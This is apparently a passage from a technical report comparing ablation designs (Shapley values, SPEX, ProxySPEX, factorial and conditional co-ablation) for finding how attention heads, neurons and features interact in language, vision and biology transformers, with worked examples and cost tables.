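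Some researchers accept the damage that heavy ablation causes. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes removing 75% of a model's heads in each of 10,000 runs per example, then fitting an additive regression with combined LASSO and ridge penalties to give each head a coefficient. Removing this many heads raises the average effect of one of eight interchangeable heads to 0.13, but only if the rest of the network still works well enough for those heads to matter.

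### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Neuron Shapley, a method for image classifiers that uses the Shapley value from game theory to average each component's effect over subsets of every size. A component's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the score, averaged over every order in which the components could be added to an empty network.

When m components are interchangeable, only the first one added changes the score, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m. For eight components this is 0.125, far above the 0.008 from random subsets at p = 0.5. The Shapley value is higher because it weights every p between 0 and 1 equally, which includes nearly empty networks where a spare component is the only one left.

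Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling orders. To save computation, they stopped following an order once the network's accuracy collapsed, and they concentrated the samples on neurons that might be among the most important. Removing the 30 highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier, almost destroyed its accuracy.

The values don't show how components work together. Each member of an AND group also has a value of 1/m, because only the last one added completes the group. Both members of an exclusive-or pair have a value of zero.

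### Recovering a few interactions

Fitting a term for every possible interaction would take far too many runs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few components. They developed the method to find which words in a prompt affect a language model's output, but it works the same way for parts of a network.

SPEX gives each set of components T a coefficient F(T), which is half the difference between the average score of runs that remove an even number of T's members and the average score of runs that remove an odd number. For a single component, this is half its average effect at p = 0.5. The exclusive-or pair has a coefficient of −0.5, although each member has a coefficient of zero.

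The method uses aliasing, which is a nuisance in ordinary fractional designs, to locate the large coefficients:

1. It makes all the components depend on eight master switches, chosen at random for each component. The switches have 256 settings, so one design takes 256 runs.
2. Aliasing adds the coefficients of many sets together, leaving 256 sums. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one.
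3. It repeats the design with chosen components flipped from present to absent or the reverse. Flipping component 7 changes the sign of a coefficient only if component 7 belongs to its set, so the pattern of signs identifies the members.
4. It uses the coefficients found so far to untangle the remaining sums, with help from two more designs of the same kind.

Flipping n components one by one would take n repeats. Kang and colleagues instead choose the flips with an error-correcting code, which needs only about 5 × log₂ n repeats and can tolerate some noise. The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs.

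Whether there are few interactions depends on how we count them. If any one of eight components is enough, the Möbius expansion from the intact model has only one nonzero term, an eight-way interaction of +1. SPEX's expansion of the same group has 255 coefficients, each of size 1/256, which breaks both assumptions. Kang and colleagues avoid the Möbius version because it amplifies noise in practice.

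Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that important interactions usually contain smaller important ones. They checked this on film reviews and captioned images, and found that dropping one word or image patch from an important set left a set that was also important more than 80% of the time.

ProxySPEX fits a series of small decision trees to random ablations, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and then extracts interactions from the trees. But a tree chooses its splits one at a time, so like forward selection it can miss an exclusive-or pair, because neither member looks useful as a first split. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do badly when large interactions occur without smaller ones.

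### Attention heads for history questions

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history rather than a refusal task. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and left all the other layers intact. This design limits the damage from heavy ablation but can't reveal interactions between distant layers.

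For each group, the experiment measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads, with each head included with probability 0.5. Each run took 1.7 seconds, so a group took about two and a half hours on one GPU. ProxySPEX and a LASSO with one coefficient per head were fitted to the same runs, and each fit was used to choose which 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads to keep. The comparison also included the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size.

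On 111 new questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. The table shows the improvements and the shares of the fitted variation that came from single heads and from interactions.

| Layers | Improvement in accuracy | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2% to 11% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 1% to 6% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
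| 30–32 | 1% to 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

It's unclear from the published labels whether the improvements are over the LASSO or over the best random subset. Many of the improvements are also small for a test of this size, where one question is worth about 0.9 percentage points. The nine comparisons use the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The largest improvement came in the early layers, where interactions were weakest. If modelling interactions were the main reason for ProxySPEX's success, we might expect the largest improvement where they were strongest. One possible explanation is that the choice of heads matters less in the last layers, which would leave less accuracy to gain there.

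In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the early layers as mostly linear and emphasise the interactions within later layers. But part of the within-layer share could come from the design. After removing heads, they scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate, doubling each one if 16 of the 32 heads remained. The effect of a head therefore depended on how many others in its layer were missing. They used this scaling in all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share rises with depth.

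These shares are averages over networks with about half the heads missing from the chosen layers, so they don't measure how strongly the heads interact in a nearly intact model. Choosing which heads to keep also favours a small sufficient set, which can leave out backup heads. But we could use the same fitted model, without more runs to fit it, to choose which heads to remove to destroy the behaviour.

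### A hidden pair in a DNA model

The best real example of a pair like the one that opened this report comes from DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in missing pieces of DNA. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied ten rows of weights in the model's feed-forward layers, chosen for their unusually large activations. Each row controls what a layer writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.

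Removing one of these rows raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum. The interaction is +2.0118.

Tzanakakis and colleagues then tested whether random subsets could reveal such interactions. They measured 118 combinations, using 78 to fit their models, 20 to set the strength of a ridge penalty, and 20 to test the predictions. The most complex model had a coefficient for each row and one for each of the 45 pairs. The table gives each model's median R² over 100 ways of dividing the 118 combinations. R² is the share of the variation in the test combinations that the model predicted, and a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

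| Prediction from | Rows at half strength | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum, rescaled | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A fitted coefficient for each row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Coefficients for rows and pairs | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The pair model had a smaller average error than the additive model in all 100 divisions. Its largest pair coefficient was for the two rows above, even though none of the 118 runs removed only those two. The random-subset design therefore found a real interaction that single ablation would have missed, using about an eighth of the 1,024 runs in a full factorial design.

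However, the ten rows were already a shortlist, so the experiment would have missed any hidden pair outside it. The interaction also depends heavily on the dose. If it were proportional to the product of the two doses, halving both would produce a quarter of the full interaction, or about 0.50, but the measured value was only 0.0528.

The researchers found a very different pair of rows in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Removing only the first row raised the loss by 287.2%, and removing only the second raised it by 2.2%. Removing both raised it by 2.1%, so once the second row was gone, removing the first did no further damage. Another implementation reproduced the result exactly.

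This matches the boulder and hiker example, where ducking matters only because the boulder is coming. Tzanakakis and colleagues don't propose a mechanism, but they point out that the two rows are positively aligned, which rules out the simplest explanation, that one directly cancels the other.

### Every combination of three features

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ran complete factorial tests on eight triplets of learned features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Each triplet had one feature from each of three layers. Most triplets came from a single biological pathway. The study ablated each triplet's features in all seven possible combinations and measured the change in features in a later layer.

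On average, removing two features together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 of 5,000 measurements and larger in 7. Kendiukhov calls this "massive redundancy" and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once.

By this report's sign convention, the conclusion should be almost the reverse. A joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects is a negative interaction, as in an AND gate, whereas backups would produce a positive one. The study therefore found almost no sign of backups and many results consistent with features working in series. Other causes, such as a later feature whose response levels off, could also produce negative interactions.

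Pairwise interactions alone can explain the fall from 74% to 59%, which Kendiukhov reports as redundancy deepening with the third feature. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 when removed alone. Removing two then has an effect of 1.48, so each pair has an interaction of −0.52. With no three-way interaction, removing all three would have an effect of 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 48% of the sum of the individual effects. The measured 59% corresponds to 1.77, which implies a three-way interaction of about +0.33. A circuit that needs all three features would produce this pattern of negative pairwise interactions and a positive three-way interaction.

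### The limits of one number per pair

Even with the sign convention settled, one number can't fully describe how two components interact if their interaction depends on which other components are present. Suppose a model refuses when at least two of heads A, B and C are present. With C present, either A or B is enough for refusal, so their interaction is +1. If C is absent, the model refuses only when both are present, and the interaction is −1. At p = 0.5 these average to zero, which makes A and B look independent.

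In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (June 2026) argue that signed pair scores conflate redundancy with synergy, their term for components that achieve more together than separately. They prove this for a model whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. The effect involves all three inputs, so no pair interacts on average, and some standard scores are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving values of +1/4 or −1/4. They say the theorem covers this kind of case and isn't a universal impossibility result.

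Their alternative measures how much a component improves the prediction in every possible context, meaning every subset of the other components. It then calculates three numbers:

- uniqueness = the smallest gain in any context
- redundancy = the gain when no other component is present − the smallest gain
- synergy = the largest gain in any context − the gain when no other component is present

If we use the gain in score, a member of an OR pair has values of 0, 1 and 0, and a member of an AND pair has 0, 0 and 1. These values can also miss redundancy. In the model that needs two of three heads, head A gets 0, 0 and 1 because it has no effect alone. The researchers' separate scores for pairs do show the redundancy, because they use the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context. For A and B, both would be 1.

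They tested this on ten heads from GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, running all 1,024 subsets. The table gives the average pair scores.

| Heads | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers with each other | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition heads with each other | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction head with S-inhibition heads | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token head with S-inhibition heads | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
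| Duplicate-token head with induction head | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction head with previous-token head | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

The duplicate-token and induction heads both help detect the repeated name, so it makes sense that they can partly replace each other. Their synergy with the S-inhibition heads agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect duplicates.

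The name movers have both kinds of score, which a single signed number would hide. But these are averages over three pairs, so different pairs could produce each kind. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but synergy is higher in both of the table's rows for such pairs. Taking the largest value from 256 contexts also tends to exaggerate noisy interactions. Testing every context is possible only for a short list of components.

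### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and a model with 1,024 heads. It leaves out the run of the intact model. For random subsets, it uses 8 × n × log₂ n runs, which is the largest budget in Butler and colleagues' main comparisons and close to the budget in their test on heads. The conditional design first removes three known heads, as in the search for backups to the name movers.

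| Design | Runs, 144 heads | Runs, 1,024 heads | Structures it can find | Structures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 144 | 1,024 | AND groups, separate contributions | OR groups |
| Singles and all pairs | 10,440 | 524,800 | OR pairs as well | OR groups of three or more |
| Fractional factorial | 288 | 2,048 | Small OR and AND groups, through average effects | Which heads interact; exclusive-or pairs |
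| Random subsets, additive fit | about 8,300 | about 82,000 | Small OR and AND groups, through average effects | Which heads interact; exclusive-or pairs; large OR groups |
| Random subsets, ProxySPEX | about 8,300 | about 82,000 | Interactions that contain important smaller ones | Exclusive-or pairs; large OR groups |
| Designed subsets, SPEX | about 27,500 | about 38,400 | A few interactions of up to about five heads, including exclusive-or pairs | Large OR groups; many weak interactions |
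| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | 2,043 | Backups for the three heads | Backups for other heads; backups that cover for each other |

The fractional factorial design's small number of runs is the minimum needed to keep single-component effects separate from pair interactions. It leaves pair interactions mixed with one another and single-component effects mixed with three-way interactions. Estimating every pair interaction separately would take at least as many runs as there are single-component and pair effects combined, which is roughly as many as testing all pairs.

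The four designs in the middle of the table also remove about half the heads in each run, so they can find what the table lists for them only if the model still works with those heads removed. Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem by removing only a few heads at a time, but the tester has to know where to start.

All of these designs would take more compute if they tested refusal. Zhou and colleagues estimate 850 GPU-hours for 1,024 single ablations with full replies, or about 50 minutes per ablation. At that rate, the 5,000 runs that took two and a half hours with history questions would take more than 4,000 hours. Scoring by the first token would take much less compute, but the tester would still need to check full replies from a sample of the random subsets, because heavily damaged models could score as complying when they are only producing nonsense.
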